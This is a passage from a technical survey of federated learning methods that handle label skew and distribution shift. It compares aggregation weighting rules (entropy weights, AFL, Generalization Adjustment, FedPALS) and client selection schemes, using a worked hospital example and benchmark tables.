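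Further experiments with stronger networks used CIFAR-100 with α = 0.03 and NICO, a set of animal photos taken in different surroundings, with α = 0.09. Entropy weighting beat FedALRC and FedGAMMA on both datasets. The comparison did not include equal weights, so it does not show whether the improvement came from using entropies or from ignoring client size.

Label noise is a particular problem for this rule because random errors make a client's labels look more varied. A client that holds one label and has 40% of its labels flipped evenly to nine others appears to have 4.7 effective labels, and its weight rises almost fivefold. Wu and colleagues found that noisy labels hurt the method considerably, and that adding a penalty on local training recovered some of the lost performance. They suggest expelling clients with extremely high entropy, but this would also remove the clients that the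 rule weights most heavily.

### Client size also counts through the number of steps

Equal or entropy weights don't fully remove the influence of client size when clients with more data also take more local steps. If hospitals A, B and C take 60, 30 and 10 small steps per round, entropy weighting gives them effective weights of about (0.56, 0.34, 0.09) and a label mix of (0.47, 0.28, 0.25), close to FedAvg's nominal mix.

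*Federated Domain Generalization with Label Smoothing and Balanced Decentralized Training* (Soltany, Pourpanah and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called FedSB, which averages the client models equally and gives every client the same training budget. Clients with more examples than the budget train on a random subset, and clients with fewer reuse some of theirs. In the held-out-domain test, FedSB raised average accuracy over FedAvg from 79.3% to 83.8% on PACS, and by less than two points on each of three other datasets. FedSB also smooths the labels, training each model towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct label. These accuracy figures do not separate the effect of smoothing from that of the equal budget.

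### Minimising the loss on the worst mixture of clients

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, avoid guessing one target mix. They assume only that the target is some mixture of the clients' distributions, and train the model for the worst one:

min over θ, max over w, of Σ w_i L_i(θ),

where L_i(θ) is the average loss on client i's data and the weights w are non-negative and sum to one. They call the approach agnostic federated learning (AFL). The objective is linear in w, so if every mixture is allowed, the worst mixture always puts all its weight on the client with the highest loss. AFL therefore tries to make the worst-served client's loss as low as possible.

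Their algorithm treats this as a game between the model and the weights. Each step has two updates:

θ ← θ − η_θ Σ w_i ∇L_i(θ)

w ← projection of w + η_w (L_1(θ), …, L_M(θ)) onto the allowed weights.

Each step updates the model to reduce the weighted loss and shifts weight towards the clients with high losses. A projection then replaces the weights with the nearest valid set. The algorithm returns the average of the models from all steps. Mohri and colleagues prove that this converges when the loss is convex in θ, so the proof does not cover neural networks.

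In the three-hospital example, a model that ignores the scan and always predicts FedAvg's label mix has a cross-entropy of 0.82 at A, 1.39 at B and 1.31 at C. Among such fixed predictions, the uniform one has the lowest worst-case loss, ln 3 (about 1.10) at every hospital. The weights that balance AFL's game are (0.392, 0.510, 0.098), which make the combined label mix exactly uniform. For this simple model, AFL therefore maximises the entropy of the combined mix, which is arguably what a server should want if it expects a uniform target. Wu and colleagues' rule scores each client separately, so it gives A and C the same weight because their entropies are equal, although A is the only hospital with many scans of label 1.

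This raises hospital A's loss from 0.82 to 1.10. An example from Mohri and colleagues has the same trade-off. Client 1 has only label 1, client 2 has labels 0 and 1 equally often, and the input carries no information. Training on the pooled data gives label 1 a probability of 3/4, and client 2's loss is then 0.84. AFL gives both labels a probability of 1/2, which lowers the worst loss to 0.69. The gain is ln(2/√3), or 0.14, and more data would not remove this difference. But client 1's loss more than doubles, from 0.29 to 0.69.

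AFL comes with a better guarantee than entropy weighting, because the uncertainty in the bound depends on the weights. It grows with the square root of what Mohri and colleagues call the skewness,

s = n Σ w_i² / n_i,

which is the total number of examples divided by the effective sample size. It equals 1 for FedAvg's weights and 10 if all the weight is on hospital C, which has a tenth of the scans. In Theorem 1 of Wu and colleagues, the sampling terms depend only on n, as if a model trained on C alone had learned from all 1,000 scans. To limit skewness, Mohri and colleagues also propose a version of AFL that penalises weights for straying from the clients' shares of the data.

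For targets that are not a mixture of clients, the bound adds b times the distance from the target to the nearest mixture, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Under label shift, a hospital with the mix (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) is a mixture of A, B and C, so AFL's guarantee covers it. A hospital that sees only diagnosis 1 lies at a distance of 0.4, because the nearest mixture is A alone, with 80% diagnosis 1. If a new scanner produces images that none of the clients could have produced, the distance is 2, and the bound is uninformative because it adds 2b to a loss that cannot exceed b. Consistent with this, AFL did well in the benchmark by Bai and colleagues when the test groups were in the training data, and poorly on new wildlife cameras.

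The guarantee is also loose when there are many small clients, since skewness then becomes very large. To address this, *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (Ro, Chen and colleagues, 2021) groups clients or their data into a few domains, such as regions or types of text, and looks for the worst mixture of domains. It also uses several local steps per round instead of AFL's single step, which would need hundreds of thousands of rounds. The server multiplies each domain's weight by exp(γ L_d), where L_d is the domain's loss and γ a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to one. The server needs only the total loss and count for each domain, which an encrypted sum can provide without revealing any one client's figures.

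Ro and colleagues trained a next-word model on posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, treating answers and questions as two domains. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Compared with FedAvg, their method lowered perplexity from 53.1 to 51.9 on answers, the harder domain, but raised it from 43.4 to 52.7 on questions.

In a live test on a Spanish phone keyboard, perplexity for Argentine Spanish fell from 56.0 to 53.4, but for Spanish in the United States it rose from 44.2 to 52.2. This is a large loss if the target turns out to be an ordinary user. The tests also used domains from training, so they do not show that optimising for the worst known domain helps on an unknown one.

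### Keeping the worst case close to the typical client

Ma and colleagues object that the client with the highest loss may be an outlier that resembles no future client. Their method, topology-aware federated learning, shifts weight towards high-loss clients as AFL does, but only within a fixed distance of prior weights p that favour "influential" clients. To set p, the server compares the clients' model parameters, links clients whose models are similar, and counts how often each client lies on the shortest path between two others. It turns these counts into weights with the same exponential rule that Wu and colleagues apply to entropies. If the allowed distance is zero and p is uniform, all clients count equally, and if the distance is unlimited, the method becomes AFL.

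Ma and colleagues compared it with FedAvg and DRFA, a later worst-case method, on clients outside the federation. For PACS, they held out one domain at a time and split each domain among five clients. For hospital mortality, they trained on 58 hospitals in three American census regions and tested on 14 in the West. They also tested brain-tumour segmentation at institutions that took no part in training.

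| Test data | Measure | FedAvg | DRFA | Topology-aware | Centralised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out PACS domains | Accuracy | 67.4% | 68.4% | 70.0% | |
| Hospitals in the West | ROC-AUC | 57.2 | 57.2 | 58.4 | 67.0 |
| Unseen tumour-imaging institutions | Dice score | 71.5 | 72.1 | 74.3 | 83.1 |

ROC-AUC is the percentage chance that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, so random guessing scores 50. The Dice score measures the overlap between predicted and true tumour areas. On the hospitals, the worst-case method gained nothing over FedAvg. The topology-aware method gained 1.2 points, which closed only a small part of the gap to centralised training, still almost nine points ahead. Comparing all clients in pairs made training take 3.6 times as long as with FedAvg. Grouping the clients into ten clusters removed most of the extra time but lowered performance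 by 0.5 points.

### Shifting weight to clients that the global model serves badly

AFL reacts to a client's loss, which can be high because the global model neglects the client or because its data are hard for any model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Domain Generalization with Generalization Adjustment*, try to separate the two causes. For each client they compute a generalisation gap G_i, the global model's loss minus the client's local model's loss, both measured on the client's training data. The objective of their method, Generalization Adjustment, adds the variance of these gaps to the usual weighted loss. They reason that a model that performs equally well on every known domain is more likely to perform well on an unknown one.

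1. The server starts with equal weights.
2. In each round, every client tests the new global model on its training data and subtracts the loss of the local model it trained in the previous round. This difference is G_i.
3. The client trains as usual and sends back its model and G_i.
4. The server updates the weights and uses them to average the models:

w_i ← w_i + d (G_i − Ḡ) / max_j (G_j − Ḡ).

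Ḡ is the mean gap, and d falls linearly from 0.05 to zero over training. The server sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest.

With the fixed-mix model, the three hospitals' gaps are 0.32, 0.70 and 0.81 when the global model predicts FedAvg's mix and each local model predicts its own hospital's mix. Starting from equal weights, one update gives (0.262, 0.355, 0.383). Hospital C gains the most weight, whereas AFL would favour B, which has the highest loss. B's labels are evenly split, so even its own model has a loss of 0.69, which the gap subtracts. This difference from AFL can disappear in deep networks, because a local model that has memorised its training data has almost no loss, and the gap then nearly equals the global model's loss.

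Zhang, Xu and colleagues state that no adjustment exceeds d, but their update rule limits only the increases, and hospital A loses 0.071 here. The rule also divides by the largest deviation, so the client with the largest gap gains the full d even when all the gaps are nearly equal. The weights would therefore keep jumping near the end of training if d did not shrink.

The table shows the weights each rule reaches in the fixed-mix model, assuming the global model always fits the weighted label mix. AFL settles at the mixture with the highest loss, and Generalization Adjustment settles at the weights that make the three gaps equal.

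| Rule | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Implied label mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | (0.50, 0.27, 0.23) |
| Equal weights | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | (0.33, 0.23, 0.43) |
| Entropy | 0.311 | 0.377 | 0.311 | (0.31, 0.25, 0.44) |
| AFL | 0.392 | 0.510 | 0.098 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| Generalization Adjustment | 0.435 | 0.329 | 0.236 | (0.40, 0.25, 0.35) |

The theoretical argument for equal gaps has a flaw. Zhang, Xu and colleagues bound the loss on an unseen domain by a weighted sum that includes each training domain's distance from it. Since nobody can measure those distances, they argue that the weights that minimise the weighted distance are approximately the ones that equalise the gaps. But the minimising weights depend on the unseen domain, while the method returns the same weights whatever that domain is. Minimising the weighted distance would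 also put all the weight on the nearest domain, just as Wu and colleagues' bound favours a single client.

The experiments used the common held-out-domain design, with one client per training domain. TerraInc contains wildlife photos from four camera locations, and OfficeHome contains images of everyday objects in four styles. The figures are average accuracies on the held-out domains over three runs.

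| Weights | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraInc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client size (FedAvg) | 82.3% | 64.1% | 42.9% |
| Equal | 82.4% | 64.6% | 44.4% |
| Generalization Adjustment | 83.6% | 65.3% | 46.3% |

Generalization Adjustment improved accuracy over FedAvg by two points on average and by three on the larger DomainNet collection. Equal weights account for about a third of the average gain. Adding the method to eight other training algorithms, including FedProx and SCAFFOLD, improved average accuracy on every dataset. ARFL responds to the same signal in the opposite way, lowering the weight of clients with high losses on the assumption that their data are corrupted. It scored slightly below FedAvg on PACS and TerraInc. Its assumption was wrong for these benchmarks, whose data are clean, but in a real federation a high loss could come from either corrupted or clean data.

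Later papers offer less independent confirmation of the method than they seem to. *Federated Domain Generalization with Latent Space Inversion* (2025) lists it among the most recent leading methods, but the DomainNet scores it reports for the method match the original paper's to the second decimal in all six domains. *Federated Domain Generalization with Data-free On-server Matching Gradient* (2025) calls the method FedGA, and the PACS and OfficeHome scores it reports for it are the original ones cut to one decimal. That paper also gives FedAvg's average on PACS as 82.7%, but its own four figures average 82.2%. Its only new scores for the method are on VLCS, which the original paper did not use, and they show a gain of 0.3 points over FedAvg.

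In *Improving Federated Domain Generalization Through Dynamical Weights Calculated from Data Influences*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that Generalization Adjustment improved FedAvg by 0.9 points on PACS, 1.1 on Office-31 (office objects from three sources) and 0.2 on OfficeHome. Their own method, DI, gained 2.3, 2.6 and 1.6 points. DI estimates how much each training example changed the client's model, and whether that change helped the global model on a small random sample of the client's data. Each client sends the server a single score, which the server combines with equal weights and a term based on the client's loss.

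On PACS, DI helped more when data were scarce. It raised FedAvg's accuracy from 82.5% to 83.6% with the full training set, and from 73.4% to 77.1% with a quarter of it. On Office-31, the gain was larger with the full set (2.9 points) than with a quarter of it (1.8 points), and on OfficeHome both gains were 1.3 points. Zhou and colleagues say they follow the original settings of Generalization Adjustment, but their FedAvg baseline on OfficeHome is 55.1%, nine points below the original. That difference is several times larger than any gain from the weights on OfficeHome.

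None of these held-out-domain experiments adds label skew within a domain. The closest evidence comes from *FedUDG*, which includes FedGA in its comparison on miniDomainNet. When α fell from 10 to 0.1, FedGA lost 9.5 points on the held-out domains, compared with 7.6 for FedPDM and 12.4 for RSCFed, so adjusting the weights gave no special protection against label skew.

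## Aggregation weights when the target's label mix is known

Hospital D may know how often it makes each diagnosis even if it has no labelled scans to share. Similarly, many companies record how much they sell in each product category without recording anything about the customers. If D tells the server its label mix, the server no longer has to assume a uniform mix or prepare for the worst mixture of clients, as AFL does. Listo Zec and colleagues call this setting target-aware federated learning. Their method, FedPALS (federated learning with parameter aggregation for label shift, revised in September 2025), chooses aggregation weights that bring the clients' combined label mix close to the target's. Clients train as they would under FedAvg and never learn the target's mix.

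### Matching the target without wasting data

Let S_i(y) be the share of label y at client i, and T(y) its share at the target. FedPALS picks the weights that minimise

Σ_y (T(y) − Σ_i w_i S_i(y))² + μ Σ_i w_i² / n_i,

with no weight below zero and all weights summing to one. The first term is the squared distance between the target's mix and the mix that the weights imply. The second term penalises uneven use of the data, because Σ w_i²/n_i is the inverse of the effective sample size. If only some clients take part in a round, the server solves the problem again for those clients.

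Suppose hospital D's mix is (0.22, 0.29, 0.49). To match it exactly, the weights must satisfy one equation per label:

- Label 1: 0.8 w_A + 0.2 w_C = 0.22
- Label 2: 0.2 w_A + 0.5 w_B = 0.29
- Label 3: 0.5 w_B + 0.8 w_C = 0.49

The only solution is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The effective sample size is 1/(0.2²/600 + 0.5²/300 + 0.3²/100), or about 556, compared with 1,000 under FedAvg, mainly because each of C's 100 scans now counts nine times as much as one of A's. A positive μ recovers some of this loss but makes the match to the target's label mix poorer.

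| μ | Weights of A, B, C | Implied label mix | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200, 0.500, 0.300 | (0.22, 0.29, 0.49) | 556 |
| 10 | 0.219, 0.514, 0.267 | (0.23, 0.30, 0.47) | 598 |
| 100 | 0.328, 0.486, 0.185 | (0.30, 0.31, 0.39) | 763 |
| 1,000 | 0.529, 0.352, 0.119 | (0.45, 0.28, 0.27) | 979 |
| No limit | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | (0.50, 0.27, 0.23) | 1,000 |

The last row gives the FedAvg weights, as it would for any set of clients. The first term can never exceed 2, so only the penalty matters when μ is very large. The penalty's sum, Σ w_i²/n_i, is smallest when w_i/n_i is the same for every client, because otherwise shifting weight from one client to another would lower it. Each weight is then proportional to the client's number of examples.

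As μ shrinks towards zero, FedPALS approaches an exact match if one exists. With more clients than labels there may be many exact matches, and FedPALS picks the one with the largest effective sample size. Suppose a fourth hospital has exactly D's mix but only 50 scans. Putting all the weight on it would match D, but the effective sample size would be 50. FedPALS instead gives it a weight of 0.08 and divides the rest among A, B and C in the same proportions as before, which gives an effective sample size of 606.

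An exact match exists only if the target lies in the convex hull of the clients' mixes, which is the set of mixes that some weighted average of the clients can produce. The server knows all the mixes, so it can check this. The hull of A, B and C covers only 34% of all possible mixes of three diagnoses, and when there are fewer clients than labels, the hull covers practically none. A target that lacks a label is especially hard to match, because an exact match must give zero weight to every client that holds that label.

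If D saw only diagnoses 1 and 2, in equal numbers, hospital A would be the only client with no scans of other diagnoses, but its mix is 80 to 20. With μ = 0, FedPALS would assign weights of about (0.66, 0.34, 0). These give a mix of (0.53, 0.30, 0.17), so about a sixth of the model's training would still be on diagnosis 3, which D never sees.

Listo Zec and colleagues tested how accuracy changes as a target leaves the hull of the clients' label mixes, using synthetic data with three labels. Client 1 had the mix (0.5, 0.5, 0) and 40 examples, and client 2 had (0.5, 0, 0.5) and 18. They moved the target in a straight line from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which is in the hull, to (0, 0.5, 0.5). FedPALS became less accurate as the distance grew but beat FedAvg throughout. The experiment is less informative than it looks, because the line runs at right angles to the hull. With μ = 0, FedPALS therefore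 gives both clients a weight of 0.5 for every target on the line, so the model stays the same and only the test data changes. Equal weights would have the same advantage over FedAvg, which weights the clients 0.69 and 0.31.

### One local step is unbiased, several are not

Let g_y(θ) be the average gradient of the loss on examples with label y. Under label shift, inputs with a given label have the same distribution everywhere, so g_y(θ) is the same at every client and at the target. Client i's expected gradient is then Σ_y S_i(y) g_y(θ), where S_i(y) is the share of its examples with label y. Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025) build on the same decomposition in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, and note that for a real dataset it is an approximation that needs enough examples of each label.

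If every client takes one step of size η from the same θ, the server's average is, in expectation,

θ − η Σ_i w_i Σ_y S_i(y) g_y(θ) = θ − η Σ_y [Σ_i w_i S_i(y)] g_y(θ) = θ − η Σ_y T(y) g_y(θ).

The bracketed term is the implied label mix, which equals T(y) when the match is exact. For example, label 3's gradient gets a weight of 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.49, exactly its share at D. On average, the server takes the same step as it would with labelled data from D, but the step is noisier than FedAvg's because the effective sample size is smaller.

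The derivation works because g_y(θ) is the same for every client, so it can move outside the sum over clients. After the first local step, g_y is no longer the same for every client, because each client computes its gradients at its own parameters.

If the hospitals train the model with only three biases until the probability of each absent label has fallen to 1%, averaging with the weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) gives predictions of about (0.13, 0.29, 0.58), although D's mix is (0.22, 0.29, 0.49). Label 1 is underpredicted most because B has half of the weight and no scans with that label.

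Unequal client sizes can cause an error separate from drift, even when the steps are tiny. If A, B and C take 60, 30 and 10 steps per round, their effective weights are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), and the model fits the label mix (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) instead of the target mix. FedNova's normalisation would correct this, but FedPALS as published does not include it. In the experiments by Listo Zec and colleagues, clients trained for a full epoch per round, so the proof does not cover them.

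### Results on targets with a new label mix

On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, Listo Zec and colleagues created ten clients, trained on nine, and used the label mix of the tenth as the target. Some splits gave all ten clients two or three random labels each, in equal amounts. For another split, they drew all ten label mixes from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.1. The table gives accuracy on the target in per cent, with standard deviations over eight random seeds. The oracle is again FedAvg trained on the target's own mix.

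| Method | Fashion-MNIST, 3 labels | Fashion-MNIST, 2 labels | CIFAR-10, 3 labels | CIFAR-10, 2 labels | CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedPALS | 92.4 ± 2.1 | 80.6 ± 23.7 | 65.6 ± 10.1 | 72.8 ± 17.4 | 62.6 ± 17.9 |
| FedAvg | 67.1 ± 22.0 | 53.9 ± 36.2 | 44.0 ± 8.4 | 46.7 ± 15.8 | 40.8 ± 9.2 |
| FedProx | 66.9 ± 20.8 | 52.9 ± 35.7 | 43.5 ± 7.2 | 47.7 ± 15.6 | 41.9 ± 9.7 |
| SCAFFOLD | 69.5 ± 19.3 | 54.9 ± 36.8 | 43.3 ± 7.4 | 46.7 ± 14.9 | 43.5 ± 10.5 |
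| AFL | 78.9 ± 14.7 | 78.6 ± 20.0 | 53.2 ± 0.9 | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 53.4 ± 11.5 |
| FedRS | 85.3 ± 13.5 | 63.1 ± 20.2 | 44.0 ± 8.0 | 49.4 ± 9.5 | 57.1 ± 11.2 |
| Oracle | 97.6 ± 2.1 | 97.5 ± 4.0 | 85.5 ± 5.0 | 89.2 ± 3.9 | 79.2 ± 3.7 |

Apart from the oracle, FedPALS has the highest average in every column, and it beats FedAvg by 22 to 27 points. FedProx and SCAFFOLD, which correct client drift but do not use information about the target, stay within three points of FedAvg.

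However, the standard deviations are very large. At α = 0.1, the standard error of an average over eight runs is about 6 points for FedPALS and 4 for FedRS, so the 5.5-point difference between them could easily be due to chance. FedPALS's lead over FedAvg is about three standard errors, which makes it much more reliable. On Fashion-MNIST with two labels, FedPALS is only two points ahead of AFL, which doesn't use the target's label mix. AFL's standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.9 on CIFAR-10 look oddly small compared with those of the other methods.

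Much of the spread probably comes from which labels each client draws. If clients draw their labels independently at random, then with two labels per client there is a 25% chance that at least one of the target's labels is missing from all nine training clients. In that case no weighting can make up for the missing label, and accuracy on the target can't exceed 50%. With three labels per client, the chance of a missing label is 12%.

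Exact matches must also be rare in these splits. A client can contribute to an exact match only if it has the same labels as the target, and the chance that at least one of the nine clients does is 18% with two labels and 7% with three. Most of these runs therefore use the nearest available mixture, and the proof of unbiasedness doesn't apply to them even for a single step. FedPALS still gains a lot, which is encouraging for targets outside the hull.

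All methods perform about equally well when each client holds all ten labels, but the differences grow as clients hold fewer labels. FedPALS still outperformed FedAvg with up to 40 local epochs per round.

### When the images differ too

The PACS and iWildCam experiments are harder for the method because the target's inputs also come from a new source. Both use domains from the benchmark by Bai and colleagues. On PACS, the clients have cartoons and sketches, and the target is another domain. Listo Zec and colleagues shuffled the training images among three clients, removed a different label from each, and cut the third client to a tenth of its size. They also removed the third client's missing label from the target. On iWildCam, 100 clients hold photos from separate cameras, and the score is macro-F1 on new cameras after 80 rounds. Each result is an average over three runs.

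| Method | PACS, accuracy (%) | iWildCam, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FedPALS, μ = 0 | 86.0 ± 2.9 | 0.13 ± 0.00 |
| FedPALS, effective sample size 25% | 84.3 ± 2.5 | 0.18 ± 0.00 |
| FedPALS, effective sample size 50% | 81.7 ± 1.2 | 0.19 ± 0.00 |
| FedPALS, effective sample size 75% | 77.3 ± 1.6 | 0.21 ± 0.00 |
| FedPALS with FedProx | 87.2 ± 4.1 | 0.23 ± 0.00 |
| FedAvg | 73.4 ± 1.6 | 0.20 ± 0.01 |
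| FedProx | 75.3 ± 1.3 | 0.21 ± 0.00 |
| SCAFFOLD | 73.9 ± 0.3 | 0.15 ± 0.01 |
| AFL | 74.5 ± 0.9 | 0.005 ± 0.0 |
| FedRS | 76.1 ± 1.6 | |
| Oracle | 90.5 ± 0.3 | |

The two datasets pull in opposite directions. PACS rewards the closest match to the target's labels, and iWildCam rewards weights close to FedAvg's.

The design of the PACS test suits FedPALS because FedAvg gives the client most like the target a weight of only about 5%. With μ = 0, the effective sample size is about 15% of the total, which implies that this client's weight is roughly 55% if the two large clients share the rest equally. But knowing the target's label mix may not be what matters most here. Listo Zec and colleagues did not test equal weights, which would give an effective sample size of about 36%, between those of the settings that scored 84.3% and 81.7%.

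Their noise test also suggests this. They added positive random amounts to the target's label shares before computing the weights, and accuracy was 88.8%, 85.2% and 81.4% at noise levels of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.5. If the noise came from a standard normal distribution, more than half of the mix at the highest level was noise, yet FedPALS still beat FedAvg by eight points. (The score at the lowest level is higher than the score without noise, so runs vary by a few points anyway.)

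FedPALS scored 86.0% on PACS and FedAvg scored 73.4%, but the change of style does not explain the gap. Both methods trained on the same three clients, and because Listo Zec and colleagues shuffled the images, each client holds a similar mix of cartoons and sketches. Reweighting the clients therefore hardly changes the styles the model learns from, so the result gives little evidence about whether FedPALS works when clients' inputs differ substantially.

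On iWildCam, FedPALS outperforms FedAvg early in training, then levels off while FedAvg catches up. With smaller values of μ, it levels off sooner and at lower performance. At the end of training, the best version of FedPALS alone is 0.01 ahead of FedAvg and level with FedProx. Listo Zec and colleagues attribute the limited gain to the rarity of many species, because a client that loses its weight may hold most of the photos of a rare animal. With μ = 0, only 8% of the effective sample size remains.

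Macro-F1 may also be the wrong score for FedPALS, because it counts every species equally, while FedPALS aims to reduce the average loss on the target's photos, where common species count most. Each camera also has its own background, so raising a client's weight to match the labels gives its background more weight too. In the hospital example, anything peculiar to C's scanner would count nine times as much per scan as anything peculiar to A's.

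### Weighting examples instead of clients

FedPALS can only reweight whole clients. The usual remedy for label shift in centralised training is to multiply each example's loss by its label's share at the target divided by that label's share in the training data, and clients could do the same. If all three hospitals multiplied their losses by (0.44, 1.07, 2.13), which is D's mix divided by the pooled mix, and the server used FedAvg's weights, a single step would match D exactly. The effective sample size would be 689 instead of 556, because every scan of a given diagnosis would get the same weight whichever hospital holds it. This also works for any target whose labels all occur somewhere in the federation, including the target outside the hull that has only diagnoses 1 and 2.

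Listo Zec and colleagues reject this option because the clients would learn about the target. Every hospital could tell from the ratios that D sees far more of diagnosis 3 than the federation does, and a shop may not want its competitors to know the equivalent about it. Whether this matters depends on the federation, since hospitals may well be willing to share such totals.

Erbani and colleagues also have clients reweight their losses, but to spot malicious clients, which is difficult when label skew makes honest clients' updates differ. The server announces one label mix before training, and each client reweights its examples as if its data had that mix, so that honest updates look alike. If the server announced the target's label mix, the same method would train the model for that target, though hospital A still couldn't produce a gradient for a diagnosis it has no examples of.

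If the target has unlabelled inputs, it can use them to estimate its label mix. In *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) train a classifier f with an extra term that discourages overconfidence, then find the ratios r(y) that maximise the average of log Σ_y f_y(x) r(y) over those inputs. Each client uses the estimates to reweight its own loss. In their objective, each client divides the target's label shares by its own shares rather than the pooled shares, so a label counts once for every client that holds it. The weighted data therefore match the target's mix exactly only if every label occurs at the same number of clients. The three hospitals satisfy this condition, but the effective sample size would be only 477, because C's 20 scans of diagnosis 1 would together count as much as A's 480.

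In the main experiments by Wu, Cao and colleagues, each of the five participating clients had a different label mix at test time than in training, and the score was the average accuracy over the clients' test data.

| Dataset | FedAvg | Estimated ratios | True ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.7 ± 3.0% | 75.2 ± 2.1% | 82.7 ± 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.2 ± 1.5% | 56.4 ± 2.4% | 57.9 ± 1.0% |

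On CIFAR-10, estimated ratios worked nearly as well as known ones. In single runs with five random clients per round, the gain over FedAvg was 14 points with 100 clients and 3 points with 200. No one has compared this approach with FedPALS on the same split, and their scores come from different tests. The two methods could be combined, with a hospital that has undiagnosed scans estimating its own label mix and sending only that to a FedPALS server.

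### What the clients have to disclose

Unlike FedAvg, FedPALS needs every client's label shares. Encrypted sums that hide each client's update from the server would not keep these shares private, because the server has to see each client's shares separately to compute the weights.

The server can often infer a client's label mix without being told it. In the model with three biases, hospital A's first step changed the biases by (+0.30, −0.07, −0.23), starting from predictions of (0.50, 0.27, 0.23). Adding the two gives (0.80, 0.20, 0), which is A's label mix. Real networks and longer local training make this harder, but attacks exist. *Whispers of Data* (2025) describes one that simulates clients with known label mixes, records how well their models generalise over time, and trains a second model to infer a real client's mix from such a record. The attack remained effective when clients used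 differential privacy, which adds noise to what they send. *Fed-Listing* (2026) describes a similar attack on graph neural networks that uses the gradients of the last layer. It requires the server to have extra data that resemble the clients' data and have the same labels.

Listo Zec and colleagues argue that inferring clients' label shares in secret would be a breach of trust, and that clients should disclose them openly. That seems right as policy, but disclosure can still do harm, since a clinic's share of HIV diagnoses may be sensitive even if no patient is identifiable.

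Open disclosure also lets a client lie about its label mix. If hospital C claimed to have exactly D's mix, FedPALS with μ = 0 would give it all the weight, and a model trained on 100 scans would replace one trained on 1,000. A positive μ limits the damage by penalising deviation from FedAvg's weights.

*Adaptation under Distributional Shifts in Centralized and Federated settings* (Breitholtz, 2025), a doctoral thesis by one of FedPALS's developers, suggests two ways for clients to disclose less. The server could infer their label shares from their updates, with their knowledge, if the inference is accurate enough to guide the weights. Alternatively, clients could send a compressed version of their label mix.

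A related method keeps each client's label set private from the other clients, but not from the server. In *Federated Learning with Heterogeneous and Private Label Sets*, Breitholtz, Listo Zec and Johansson (2025) send each client only the part of the last layer that belongs to its own labels, so a hospital never learns which other diagnoses the federation covers. The server, which must know which labels each client holds, averages each label's weights over the clients that hold that label. Accuracy was only slightly lower than when every client knows all the labels.

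## Which clients to train on in each round

The server can only weight the clients that take part in a round, and in a large federation most clients sit out each round. Under label skew, the few that train may have a label mix far from that of all clients combined. Suppose each client holds two of ten labels, drawn at random, and the server picks ten clients. As in the earlier split among ten such clients, each label then has an 11% chance of being absent, and only about 26% of rounds include all ten labels.

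Random selection evens out these gaps over many rounds. But when clients take several local steps, all ten lower the score of any absent label throughout the round, and later rounds have to correct this.

### Balancing the labels within a round

The most direct remedy for label skew is to choose clients whose labels complement one another. *Boosting Federated Learning with FedEntOpt* (Lutz, Steidl and colleagues, 2024) does this using the clients' label counts.

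1. Each client sends its label counts to the server once, before training.
2. In each round, the server picks one client at random.
3. It then adds the client that makes the entropy of the combined label counts highest, and repeats this until the round is full.
4. Clients that trained recently go into a buffer, and the server cannot pick them again until enough others have had a turn.

If two of the three hospitals train in each round, the server pairs A with B when it picks either of them first, and C with B when it picks C first. Without a buffer, B would train in every round, A in two thirds of them and C in one third. The average label mix would be (0.37, 0.33, 0.30), compared with (0.50, 0.27, 0.23) in the pooled data. Choosing clients by entropy therefore also changes the label mix the model fits, much as changing the aggregation weights would.

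The buffer prevents the server from repeatedly training on the same few complementary clients. Lutz and colleagues set it to hold 50% of the clients for Dirichlet splits and 70% for splits with a fixed number of labels. They also tested an older rule that selects clients by their label counts. It reached 34.8% on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, about 12 points below random selection, and they suspect it overfitted to a subset of clients.

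The results below are for CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 500 rounds and a small network. The test set counts as pooled because, like the pooled training data, it has equal numbers of every label.

| Split | Clients per round | Random selection | FedEntOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 10 | 46.6% | 52.8% |
| α = 0.2 | 10 | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Two labels per client | 10 | 51.6% | 53.5% |
| Three labels per client | 4 | 52.8% | 56.5% |

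The gain with two labels per client is only two points, although most random rounds in that split miss a label. The gain is larger at α = 0.1, probably because client sizes also vary widely there and a single large client can dominate a round. Selection matters more when fewer clients train in each round. With a larger network at α = 0.1, FedEntOpt beat random selection by 5.5 points with ten clients per round, and by about 15 points with five, according to Lutz and colleagues.

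They also tested a private version that adds random noise to the label counts, and its accuracy was nearly the same. This is unsurprising because the noise has a standard deviation of about three images, while the average client holds 500. The noise hides whether any one image is in the count, but the server could still clearly see a clinic's label mix.

Düsing and Cimiano (2025), in *Distribution-Controlled Client Selection to Improve Federated Learning Strategies*, use encrypted sums to hide each client's label counts from the server. The server picks ten clients at random, then adds up to five more, choosing each to bring the round's combined label counts closer to either a balanced mix or the pooled mix. On MNIST at α = 0.1, FedAvg's F1 score (weighted by label frequency) rose from 0.50 to 0.71 with the pooled mix as the reference and to 0.78 with the balanced mix. Part of this gain may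 come from training on up to 15 clients per round instead of ten.

When some labels were rare in the whole federation, the pooled label mix was a better reference for choosing clients than a balanced one. This is a little surprising, because Düsing and Cimiano set the test data aside before they created the imbalance, so it kept its original label mix. The balanced reference may have done worse because it makes the server repeatedly choose the few clients that hold a rare label.

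### Choosing clients unlike the others

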